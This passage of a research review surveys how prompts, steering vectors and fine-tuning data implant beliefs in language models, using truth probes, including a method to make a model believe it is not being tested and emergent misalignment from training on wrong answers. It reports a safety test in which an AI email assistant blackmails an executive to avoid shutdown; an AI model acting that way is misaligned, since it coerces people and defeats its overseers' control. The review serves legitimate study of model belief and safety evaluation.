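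The model's role seems to matter more than the subject. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, written at the user's request, hardly moved the margin. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin recovered substantially but stayed below zero.

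The margin reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the result doesn't depend on the replay. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version, and there was little change in the 4-billion-weight version.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret all this as role-play, not as a change in the model's knowledge. The quick reversals support this interpretation, because the model does not consistently hold a view that flips whenever the speaker changes. But the role-play affects more than the output, since it also changes activations that a carefully trained probe reads as truth. The probe may still be following what the current speaker would endorse, because opposite day is only one way for the expected answer and the true answer to differ. The researchers also measured the activations after the answer was in place, so they could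 not test whether the probe's direction affects which answer the model gives.

### The disagreement over prompting

Slocum and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues both tested system prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, with apparently opposite results. In Slocum's study, the standard truth probe rated most prompted claims as true, but not the egregious ones. In Sturgeon's study, the character's false beliefs stayed well inside the false region under persona prompts. The effect was also small on Qwen 3 8B, where prompting raised the falsehoods a character believes by 0.033 on the calibrated scale, relative to those it rejects. The difference was positive for only 9 of the 15 personas.

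The two studies agree about behaviour. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models gave up their claims when challenged, and Sturgeon and colleagues' prompted personas stood by their era's errors even less often than the fine-tuned ones. Based on their adversarial probes, Slocum and colleagues also describe prompted claims as internally distinct from genuine knowledge. The studies therefore conflict only on the standard probe, which the two teams used differently.

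| | Slocum and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt does | Asserts the claim as convincingly as possible | Assigns an identity, era and manner of speaking |
| Where the statement appears | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn |
| What the probe learned from | Multiple-choice answers in chat format, in the edited model | Plain statements, in the original model |
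| What counts as a change | The false option reads as true and the true option as false | The statement's score rises on a calibrated scale, or relative to other statements |

The prompts gave the models very different information. One kind made a persuasive case for the claim, so the model only had to accept it. A statement that repeats the claim also fits that context well, which may raise the score of a probe that is partly sensitive to coherence. The Darwin prompt only describes a character, so the model has to infer that such a man would believe in the aether, and that inference gives it no information about light. Neither team tried the other's kind of prompt. Testing a prompt that argued for the aether on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale would show how much this difference matters.

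Whether the scored sentence is in the user's turn or the assistant's could matter just as much. A sentence in the user's turn is somebody else's assertion, so a model can play Darwin while representing it as false, whereas a sentence in the assistant's turn is the character's own. Lampinen and colleagues also scored answers in the assistant's turn, so both teams that found large changes were reading the model's own words. Sturgeon and colleagues state that rescoring their data by Slocum and colleagues' method makes no significant difference, but the appendix they cite reports a different check, of whether probes retrained after fine-tuning agree with the original probe. Without figures for the change of turn, this explanation remains open.

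The two measures could give conflicting results even if the models' activations had changed in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe scores false statements −5 on average and true ones 5. A prompt raises the false option from −1 to 0.2 and lowers the true option from 1 to −0.2. Slocum and colleagues would count this as a complete success because both options have crossed zero. On the calibrated scale, the false option has risen only 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.52. An advantage of their measure is that a shift common to all statements cannot satisfy it, because the two options must move in opposite directions.

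Sturgeon and colleagues used only the original probe to measure the effect of prompting, so it is unknown whether a probe fitted with the persona prompt in place would have detected a larger change.

Work on prompting in general gives some reason to expect a difference. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave language models the same texts under two instructions, such as naming the topic and naming the emotion, and did the same with images in models that accept them. They then looked for the simplest transformation that turned one set of activations into the other. Adding a fixed vector, then rotating and uniformly rescaling the result, explained much of the change. Nearly reproducing the arrangement of the activations under the second instruction also required mixing the dimensions with one another. They did not include truth among the properties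 they measured. But if a persona prompt acts the same way, the fixed vector would shift a probe's scores for all statements equally and cancel out when researchers compare two groups of statements. The rotation and mixing would not cancel out, and could lead a probe fitted without the prompt to misread activations recorded with it.

The choice of claims may also explain part of the conflict. Slocum and colleagues' prompts failed on egregious claims, and many errors of past centuries contradict science that Llama has learned well. Sturgeon and colleagues did not grade their statements by plausibility, so we can't tell how many were egregious.

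In-context examples raise a further doubt about the persona results. Llama answered in character 25% of the time with 10 biographical examples in the context and 50% of the time with 32, but the protection gap between believed and rejected falsehoods was +0.88 in both cases. If the gap measured how far the model had taken on the character's beliefs, it should have been larger with 32 examples.

### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

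Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a single account of examples and steering. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses about what kind of text it is producing. For instance, *c* might be that the speaker is a psychopath, and *c*′ that the speaker is not. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of *c* after reading a context *x* are

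log *o*(*c* | *x*) = log [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c*′)] + log [*p*(*x* | *c*) / *p*(*x* | *c*′)]

The first term is the prior, which is how likely *c* is under the model without any context. The second is the evidence in the context.

The second term, the evidence from the examples, would grow in proportion to *N* if each of *N* examples counted equally, but earlier work on long prompts found diminishing returns that follow a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore make the evidence proportional to *N*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, where *α* sets how quickly the returns diminish.

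Steering changes the prior. Suppose that the concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that the log odds rise in proportion to the distance along it. Adding *m* copies of the steering vector then changes the log odds by the same amount in every context. The complete equation is

log *o*(*c* | *x*) = *a* · *m* + *b* + *γN*<sup>1−*α*</sup>

where *b* is the log odds with no steering or examples, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *γ* is the weight of the evidence. The probability of an answer that fits *c* is 1/(1 + e<sup>−log *o*</sup>). Behaviour tips from one hypothesis to the other when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

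*N*\* = [−(*am* + *b*) / *γ*]<sup>1/(1−*α*)</sup>

To illustrate with invented values, let *a* = 1, *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5. With no examples, the log odds are −4 and the model gives the psychopath's answer about 2% of the time. Nine examples add √9 = 3, which brings the log odds to −1 and the probability to 27%. At 16 examples the probability reaches 50%. One unit of steering towards the persona lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 9, and one unit away from it raises the number to 25. Near the tipping point, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the model's behaviour abruptly.

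The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism. The researchers asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 example answers and at a range of steering strengths. They fitted the four constants to the average behaviour and predicted the results for strengths they had left out. The predictions correlated with the observed probabilities at 0.98 and with the observed tipping points at 0.97. The probabilities correlated about as well in two other small models and in Llama 3.1 70B. The fit was looser, at 0.87, for traits the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science.

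These correlations are high for an equation with four constants, but the predictions are for steering strengths between those already measured on the same personas, so they don't show that the equation would work for a new persona without refitting. The equation also holds only for moderate steering. Beyond a certain strength, which varies with the persona, the answers drift towards an even split between "Yes" and "No". One small model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering.

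Bigelow and colleagues call the quantity in their equation "belief", but it concerns which character is speaking, and they measure it only by the model's answers. A model could become almost certain that it is playing Darwin and still represent the aether theory as false. Their account predicts well when a prompt or steering vector will change what a model says, but it leaves open whether what the model represents as true also changes.

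Lampinen and colleagues found a result that does not fit the equation as it stands. They identified a direction, read just before the model answers, and pushing the activations along it made "Yes" more likely. On the chakra questions, the push did this with no prior conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "Yes" less likely. To fit this result, the constant *a* in the equation would have to change sign partway through a conversation. The reversal is not universal, since the same push worked consistently in the consciousness conversation. Bigelow and colleagues may not have seen a reversal because their contexts were lists of short, similar questions and answers.

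Neither team ran belief-depth tests on steered models. They measured only the model's immediate answer, as Marks and Tegmark did when they steered a model to treat false statements as true. They did not challenge the steered model or ask it to reason from the claim, so we don't know where steering belongs on the proposed spectrum.

Such a test would need some care, because a truth probe cannot judge steering at the layer where the researcher applies it. For a linear probe with direction *θ*, adding *m* copies of a vector *d* gives

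*s*(*x* + *md*) = *s*(*x*) + *m*(*θ* · *d*)

so any vector that overlaps with the probe's direction raises the score by simple arithmetic. Behavioural tests have a different difficulty. If the vector stays on during the challenge, a model may defend its claim only because the vector is still pushing it, and if the researcher switches the vector off, all that remains of the intervention is the model's earlier sentence in the context.

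### A model trained to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to change how a model treats its prompt by training it on documents that each followed a tag stating a fact. Their method, prompt-conditioned synthetic document fine-tuning, alters the weights once, after which a user can implant a new claim by typing it into the tag. They designed it for safety testing, where researchers may need a model to believe, for example, that it is not being tested, and would otherwise have to train a new model for each such belief.

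During training, the model learns to predict the document but not the tag. The main version, built on Qwen3-8B, used about a thousand facts with roughly 500 documents each. Some of the facts were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The researchers also included ordinary requests with a missing, empty or irrelevant tag, and trained the model to answer them as the original model would. Models trained without these requests often asserted false facts even without a tag.

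Belief in unseen facts rose from 9% to 86% of answers, and the rise depended more on the number of training facts than on the number of documents. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact only raised the share of answers that acted on the fact without citing the tag from 28% to 32%.

The 86% was measured under favourable conditions, because the same language model wrote both the test facts and the training facts. After training on 4,000 facts, the share was about 60% on false claims from two public datasets, compared with about 76% on the researchers' own. The much larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it was mostly following the tag as an instruction. It acted on the fact without citing the tag at most 20% of the time.

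The trained model kept to the claim less reliably under push-back than when asked simple questions. On a set of 80 false facts, it still held the claim in 47% of conversations after the user had told it twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, compared with 0.6% for the original model given the same fact in the same tag. How well a prompted claim survives a challenge therefore depends heavily on how the model has been trained to use its prompt.

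To find out whether the model privately rejected the facts, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words by estimating how a small change in them would alter the model's final layer. The researchers counted how many of the ten strongest words at each layer expressed falsity, using a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms. These are the average counts at the point where the model has just finished reading the tag:

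| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on thousands of documents about that one fact | 0.006 | – |
| Prompt-conditioned | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model recognizes the falsehood, but the prompt-conditioned model shows almost no sign of doing so. The results did not change when the researchers fitted a separate lens on each trained model, which makes it less likely that the original lens missed doubts that the trained models encoded in a new way.

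Another check makes the readout harder to interpret. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Training had therefore reduced the signs of doubt about system prompts in general. The trained models may treat more of that text as true, or they may no longer compare it with their stored knowledge. The readout also didn't predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would defend when challenged, with a correlation of 0.03.

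The later training rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag in either its reasoning or its answers. Before this stage, a model that treated the fact as an instruction tended to reveal this by citing the provided facts. The reward removed that clue, so a higher belief score could mean either that the model believes the fact or that it has learned not to mention the tag. In one failed run, the model learned to write almost no reasoning and reached a perfect belief score.

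Scores on tests that the reward did not target directly are more informative, and they changed much less. The share of claims that survived push-back rose from 47% to 55%, while the score on questions that assumed the true version of events fell slightly. Among these models, the lens did predict behaviour to some extent, as facts that brought up more words for falsity were less likely to survive push-back (correlation −0.37).

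The researchers also tried the method in a safety test in which an AI email assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. They told the 27-billion-weight model, which had been through both stages of training, that the mailbox was live and the deployment real. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with this fact in the tag, 13 with it in the ordinary system prompt, and 13 without it. Its output had rarely expressed suspicion of a test even without the fact, so there was little suspicion to correct. The two stages of training made a much larger difference than any fact in the tag. The original model blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained model did so in 33 of 240.

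## How the framing of training data sets the depth

The words around a claim matter in training data as well as in a prompt. In several experiments, the claim stays the same and only its presentation in the training data changes. The trained models differ in how deeply they believe the claim and in how they behave on unrelated subjects.

### Warnings and pretence

Slocum and colleagues tested whether warnings on the training documents would stop a model from believing them. One version began every document with a sentence stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Another also identified the untrue parts of the story, and a third labelled each document a fake from "Makebelievistan". These warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked, the model could easily tell that such documents were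 untrustworthy. Either it did not apply that ability during training, or it learned the claims anyway.

An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompts said the claims were false but told the model to treat them as true when talking to the user. Without the prompt, the trained model believed none of the claims. The same instruction at the top of a document prevented belief only in egregious claims, though it also lowered scores on the context comparison test.

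Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend gives the model a role, and that training then changes this role rather than what the model takes to be true outside it. They did not look for such a role in the model's activations. The behaviour also fits a simpler account, in which the model learned to assert the claims only when told to pretend. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting, relies on a similar effect.

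### Five grades of wrong answers

In that experiment, the training data included the instruction to pretend. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues told a model to answer questions wrongly, then deleted the instruction and trained on only the questions and wrong answers. The examples therefore show an assistant confidently giving false answers for no apparent reason.

The questions covered four harmless subjects: school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. To get answers that were wrong to different degrees, the researchers had the model rewrite each wrong answer three times, making it worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, an answer in the least wrong grade was Madrid, and an answer in the most wrong grade was that the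 tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each grade and then asked it two sets of unrelated questions, one that Betley and colleagues used to detect emergent misalignment and one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In each subject, the less the original model believed a grade of answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The strength of this correlation was above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on AISI's. Scores on a general knowledge test mostly held up, so damage to the model probably doesn't explain the misalignment.

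However, answers in the higher grades are more obviously unhelpful as well as harder for the model to believe, and the model wrote them while following an order to be wrong. Using persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, the researchers found more signs of dishonesty and overconfidence in the higher grades of data, even before training. The model may therefore have become misaligned by imitating an assistant that misleads on purpose. Belief would still matter under this explanation, because the model must know the right answer to recognise that the assistant in the examples is giving wrong ones.

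### Why the measures of belief disagree

After training, three measures of what the model believed gave different results.

- In its own written answers to new questions, the model was about as wrong as the examples it had learned from.
- On multiple-choice questions that listed the true answer beside one from each grade, it still gave the true answer a higher probability.
- A truth probe had more trouble telling the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth, and the trouble grew with the grade.

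Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency. It probably arises because each measure depends on a different part of the computation. Training directly rewarded wrong answers to open questions, so the written answers changed most. It never involved choosing a letter from a list. A list also includes the correct answer, so the model only has to pick it out, and knowledge from pretraining can still determine which option it chooses.

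The probe instead measures the activations for a statement that is already complete. It may score the trained falsehoods as more like truths because the model has revised what it represents as true. But as with other implanted claims, some of the change may only reflect that training made such answers more probable as text.

### One fact in two framings

Developers update models with new facts that contradict old ones, whereas they have little reason to train on answers about floating towers. If a model has learned the old fact, a correct update contradicts what it learned, just as a falsehood would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B clearly represented as true, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and trained it on the opposite of each. They excluded events after the model's training data ended, because the model had no earlier belief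 about them to overturn.

The false answers came in two versions. For the *instructed* version, the system prompt told the model producing the data to answer questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, as if Remain had won the referendum, and never to admit that this was false. For the *immersive* version, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won and what happened afterwards, and told the model that it knew this to be true. Both versions covered the same kinds of question at similar length. Some questions were direct, while others, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris for someone living in London, depended on the referendum result without mentioning it.

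The researchers removed the system prompt in both cases before training, so the trained model never saw the instruction to answer wrongly or the description of the other world. Any difference between the two framings' effects had to come from the answers themselves.

To measure what remained of the old belief, they scored true and false statements about each fact with a truth probe. If *s* is the probe's score, then

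surviving belief = (mean *s* of true statements − mean *s* of false statements) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by *σ* puts different facts on a common scale. A large positive value means that the trained model still represents the true fact as truer than the implanted one, and a value below zero means that the falsehood has overtaken it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *σ* is 1.5 and that the true and false statements average 2 and −1 before training. The model's prior belief in the fact is then 2. If the averages after training are 0.5 and 1.1, surviving belief is −0.4.

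Every model trained on instructed data asserted its false fact, so testing their answers could not have told them apart. But they differed in how much they still believed the truth, and this surviving belief closely tracked misalignment, with a correlation across facts of 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on AISI's. The exception was the model trained on a falsehood about Pluto, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. The 0.96 probably covers only the other 11 facts, because the researchers note that it excludes Pluto when they repeat it in a later comparison.

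Immersive data led to deeper belief, with surviving belief below zero for most facts. It also led to less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. The exception was a fact about mitochondria, where the two versions tied on AISI's questions, though the immersive model did better on Betley's. The advantage was large for the mitochondria, Pluto and the largest ocean, but was almost zero for some other facts, including one about Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

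This result is hard to fit on a single scale of depth. Sturgeon and colleagues put emergent misalignment at the deep end of their spectrum, but here the most misaligned models were those that had absorbed the trained claim least. Training can evidently change a model's behaviour broadly even when it changes one belief only shallowly.

Surviving belief does not fully explain the misalignment, because as surviving belief increased, misalignment rose more slowly in the immersive models than in the instructed ones. The framing must also have affected behaviour in some other way. The instructed answers may have kept traces of the instruction that produced them. They scored higher than the immersive answers for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what somebody wants, on all seven facts checked. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that the higher scores may only reflect the compliant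 stance specified in their prompt.

Ordinary screening would have missed the more damaging version. A safety classifier and a GPT-4o judge each flagged at most about 2% of any false-fact dataset, although both flagged at least three-quarters of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. A simple classifier based on word counts told instructed from immersive answers with 89% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 60% when it was trained on six facts and tested on a seventh, so it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact.

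The immersive prompts resemble the descriptions used in synthetic document fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger also found that models acted on false facts more when the facts were written as narrative. If models become misaligned because they still believe the truth, training on synthetic documents should cause little misalignment for plausible claims and more for egregious ones, which models believe less deeply. Nobody has tested this prediction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters on questions and answers, and only in Qwen and Gemma models.

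### Trained claims and unrelated claims

When the instructed models were misaligned, they continued to represent the truth. Sturgeon and colleagues found that misaligned models represented some falsehoods as truer than before. These findings are compatible because they concern different statements.

| | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Harmless but false answers about one fact | Bad medical advice |
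| Statements scored | The trained fact and its true version | 13 categories, with none for the trained medical claims |
| Probe measure | Gap between true and false statements after training | Change in the score of false statements |
| Main finding | More misalignment where the truth still outranks the trained falsehood | Higher scores for some falsehoods, mainly about atrocities |

Both could be true of the same model. A model trained to give bad medical advice might still represent the advice as false, become misaligned by giving it anyway, and then start to represent denials of atrocities as truer. Training would then have changed how the model represents unrelated claims more than how it represents the claims it was trained on, which would change little.

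Scoring both groups of statements in both kinds of model would test this. If the bad medical claims stayed well inside the false region while the scores for denials of atrocities rose, the two studies would be describing different parts of one process. If scores for the medical claims rose as much as those for the denials, a clash between the model's output and its internal representations would poorly explain that misalignment. The instructed and immersive models allow a further test because they assert the same fact but differ in misalignment. If scores for the denials rose equally in both, the change that Sturgeon and colleagues measured would not explain that difference.

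Two findings in *Knowingly Wrong* are also in tension. Across the single facts, the most misaligned models were those in which the probe still clearly favoured the truth, but across the five grades, they were those in which the probe had most trouble separating the trained kind of falsehood from the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues treat both as internal inconsistency, but the measures conflict in opposite ways. With single facts, the probe favours the truth while the model's answers are false, whereas with the worst grades, the multiple-choice probabilities favour the truth.

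Variety in the data may explain the difference. Training on one false fact is unlikely to change how the model represents falsehoods in general, but training on wrong answers to well over a thousand questions might. The results for the five grades would then resemble those of Sturgeon and colleagues, whose models also learned from thousands of bad answers. This is speculative, and testing it would require using the same probe measure in both experiments and increasing the number of different falsehoods in steps.

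### First-person reactions

Training data can also convey a belief that it never states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, to predict how such a belief would spread. In Beck's model, a person's core beliefs about themselves shape their immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. Someone who believes they are incapable might, for example, blame themselves for a failure and give up early.

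The researchers studied three negative beliefs (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their positive opposites. For each belief, they trained a model on about 343 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

They tested ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on situations that each came with six possible replies, one for each belief. The model's choice was the reply *r* with the highest average log probability per token in context *c*:

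score(*r* | *c*) = (1/|*r*|) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*r*<sub>*t*</sub> | *c*, *r*<sub><*t*</sub>)

where |*r*| is the number of tokens in the reply. Taking the average prevents longer replies from scoring lower only because of their length.

The main results are for five levels of Beck's model that the training questions did not cover: general statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. At these levels, the models' choice of the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from a chance level of 16.7% to between 31% and 41%. The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of choices with the same positive or negative tone, against 33% by chance. A change of mood alone would have raised all three beliefs of that tone equally. However, training on "unlovable" raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

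To isolate the effect of framing, Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways. The table gives the shift, in percentage points, at the untrained levels.

| Presentation of the sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
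| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned the sentences about equally well in all four formats, and Qwen3 8B learned the worksheet best even though the belief spread least from it. Differences in how well the models learned the text therefore cannot explain the ranking. The word "I" does not explain it either, because the thought record was in the first person and still had less effect than Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a belief spreads most when the model produces the reactions as its own replies. The formats also differed in other ways, so the speaker may not be the only cause.

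Even the worksheet kept at least half of the effect, so attributing a reaction to someone else does not make it harmless as training data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a similar transfer from fiction. Its training stories suggest only through body language that a human helper likes or dislikes a task, and the assistant adopts the preference.

### Knowing an answer and giving it

The self-beliefs also changed how models used factual knowledge. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions and looked only at those that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model answered correctly without that option. The incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. The largest difference was in Qwen3 8B, where the incapable version gave it 20.3% and the capable version 3.6%.

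The incapable versions still had the knowledge, because without the extra option they answered about as many questions correctly as the capable ones. They also hadn't simply learned the phrase, which appeared in only four of their training replies. The training changed whether the models used their knowledge, so a test of answers alone could wrongly suggest that they lacked it.

Prompts reproduced 14 of the 16 behavioural effects of training, across four tasks in four models. They gave untrained models the belief as a single sentence, as a description of a persona, or as that description with examples. The most effective prompt for each model shifted its choices at the untrained levels by 6.7 to 21.4 points. The two effects that prompts did not reproduce were both in Qwen3 8B, where training raised "I don't know" answers by 15.8 points relative to the capable version and no prompt raised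 them by more than 2.2.

A trained belief and a persona description in the prompt can produce similar behaviour in different ways. When Wu and colleagues controlled for how closely each reply resembled the text the model had been given, the effect of the trained belief remained, but the effect of the persona description almost vanished. The description also named some of the patterns the test measures, which made the prompted version an easier task.

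Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a larger difference between prompting and training on the same examples. Their datasets were narrow and factually defensible, on subjects such as workplace policy and personal finance. Putting examples in the prompt showed which way a model's political views would shift, but fine-tuning shifted them further, in some cases until the model endorsed political violence.

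Wu and colleagues have good evidence of generality but little on the other two properties of belief depth. They did not challenge the trained models with contrary evidence or use truth probes. The belief persisted after a change of role, though the shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. Another check suggests that much of the effect did not depend on the situation described. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting each reply's score after the neutral prompt "Say something" reduced the shift to 6.1 points, and the shift was no longer specific to the trained belief.

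The trained models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained on harmful advice. Training can therefore change behaviour well beyond its content without making a model broadly misaligned. This fits the account in *Knowingly Wrong* if a model has no firm belief about its own worth for the training to contradict, but neither study tested that.

### Conversations and documents

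Training on conversations also had broader effects than training on documents in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views. The effect was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still influenced a separate task that measures gender bias. In the other, they trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. These changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions, but not their answers to more distant questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

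The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. But the two experiments covered different subjects, and one used conversations that expressed political values while the other used documents that described the world. A political value can affect a decision directly, whereas a fact about factory farming affects one only if the model cares about the animals or something else at stake. The study therefore can't show whether the format or the content made the difference.

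Some other evidence favours the conversational format. *From Style to Facts* trained Google's Gemini 1.5 models on datasets that varied in format and kind of information. Knowledge generalised much better from questions and answers than from articles. A model trained on questions and answers gets practice at using facts to answer questions, as it will have to do later.

Documents can still have wide effects. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained models on documents that described the users of AI assistants as well-meaning or hostile. Each model came to endorse the description it had read, and a truth probe rated the claims in that description as truer than those in competing ones. The documents also changed how good and safe the models considered the world in general. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3.1, the safety rating was 2.5 after the friendly documents and 1.4 after the hostile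 ones. This effect seems broader than the one in the ICML study, though it concerns the models' views more than their behaviour on a task.

Details of the document recipe can also decide whether a belief affects behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), documents described which coding habits various authorities reward. Early versions reliably produced the belief in answers to direct questions, but it often had no effect on downstream tasks. The researchers had started from the method of Slocum and colleagues but dropped its web pages and its tag. A model can learn to associate a belief with the tag, which partly suppresses the belief when the tag is absent. The drawback of the change is that a model can identify implanted beliefs slightly more easily when asked about them. If an implanted belief doesn't affect a downstream task, the cause may therefore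 be a precaution in the recipe, such as the tag, rather than the use of documents.

Slocum and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they used both formats to implant the same kind of claim. Synthetic conversations mixed with ordinary ones also implanted false facts well, and warnings in the conversations again reduced belief only in egregious claims. The formats differed sharply only when the researchers told the model to pretend. In a conversation, the model can play the assistant without believing what the assistant says, but a document has no such role for it to play.

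## Released models before and after ordinary post-training

Researchers built the models described so far in order to study false claims or bad behaviour. Nearly every model in public use has been through ordinary post-training, which isn't meant to implant any particular falsehood. Several developers publish both a pretrained base model and the assistant they made from it, so researchers can compare the two.

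Laubrock studied six families of open models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, to separate what a model represents from how it uses that information to answer. The study compared the models' answers with the results of truth probes and similar classifiers. Post-training changed the answers a good deal, improving one judgement and worsening another. It changed what the probes could decode much less.

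### Measuring sensitivity

Accuracy is a poor measure here because some models give the same answer to almost every question. Laubrock used d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one answer. Each statement gets a score, the log probability of "True" minus that of "False". The AUC of these scores then gives

d′ = √2 · *z*(AUC)

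where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

For example, five true and five false statements make 25 true-false pairs. If the true statement scores higher in 19 of them, the AUC is 0.76 and d′ is 1.0. If it scores higher in only six, the AUC is 0.24 and d′ is −1.0, so the scores still separate true from false statements, but in reverse. A bias towards "False" lowers all ten scores equally and leaves d′ unchanged, even if the model then answers "False" every time.

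### One judgement repaired, another impaired

The first judgement was whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every model, before and after post-training. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest measurable d′ is 4.54, and no probe scored below 4.31. The models' answers were another matter:

| Model | d′ of answers, base model | d′ of answers, assistant |
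|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable because those models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False".

A further test suggests why the Apertus and OLMo 2 base models did badly. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements about cities and applied it to negated ones, which it ranked in the wrong order. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning of the models, a probe trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly. Post-training had therefore changed something about how these two models represent truth at the point where the answer forms, although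 a probe trained directly on negated statements was perfect both before and after fine-tuning.

On varied facts without negation, post-training made little difference. The OLMo 2 base model scored 1.79, already close to its probe's 2.15, and the post-trained assistant scored 1.84. The information stored in the models limited their scores here, so using it better could not help much.

The second judgement was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Median probe scores were 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. A classifier that only counted words did as well or better, so the clues were mostly ordinary vocabulary and style. The models made little use of these clues in their answers. Given the same prompt, the assistant did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and d′ fell by 0.34 on average. For Qwen3 8B, d′ on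 the newspaper segments fell from −0.36 to −1.01.

On the chat messages, most of the assistants treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing. The AI messages in this collection actually used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of stiff, formal AI prose, but could not test this.

The average decline appeared across three wordings of the prompt, though individual results varied a lot. It was also a decline in the models' graded preferences more than in their decisions. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts, so a user would mainly have noticed the repeated answer.

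### The threshold explanation

Some gaps between probes and answers have a simpler cause. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, which looks like hidden knowledge.

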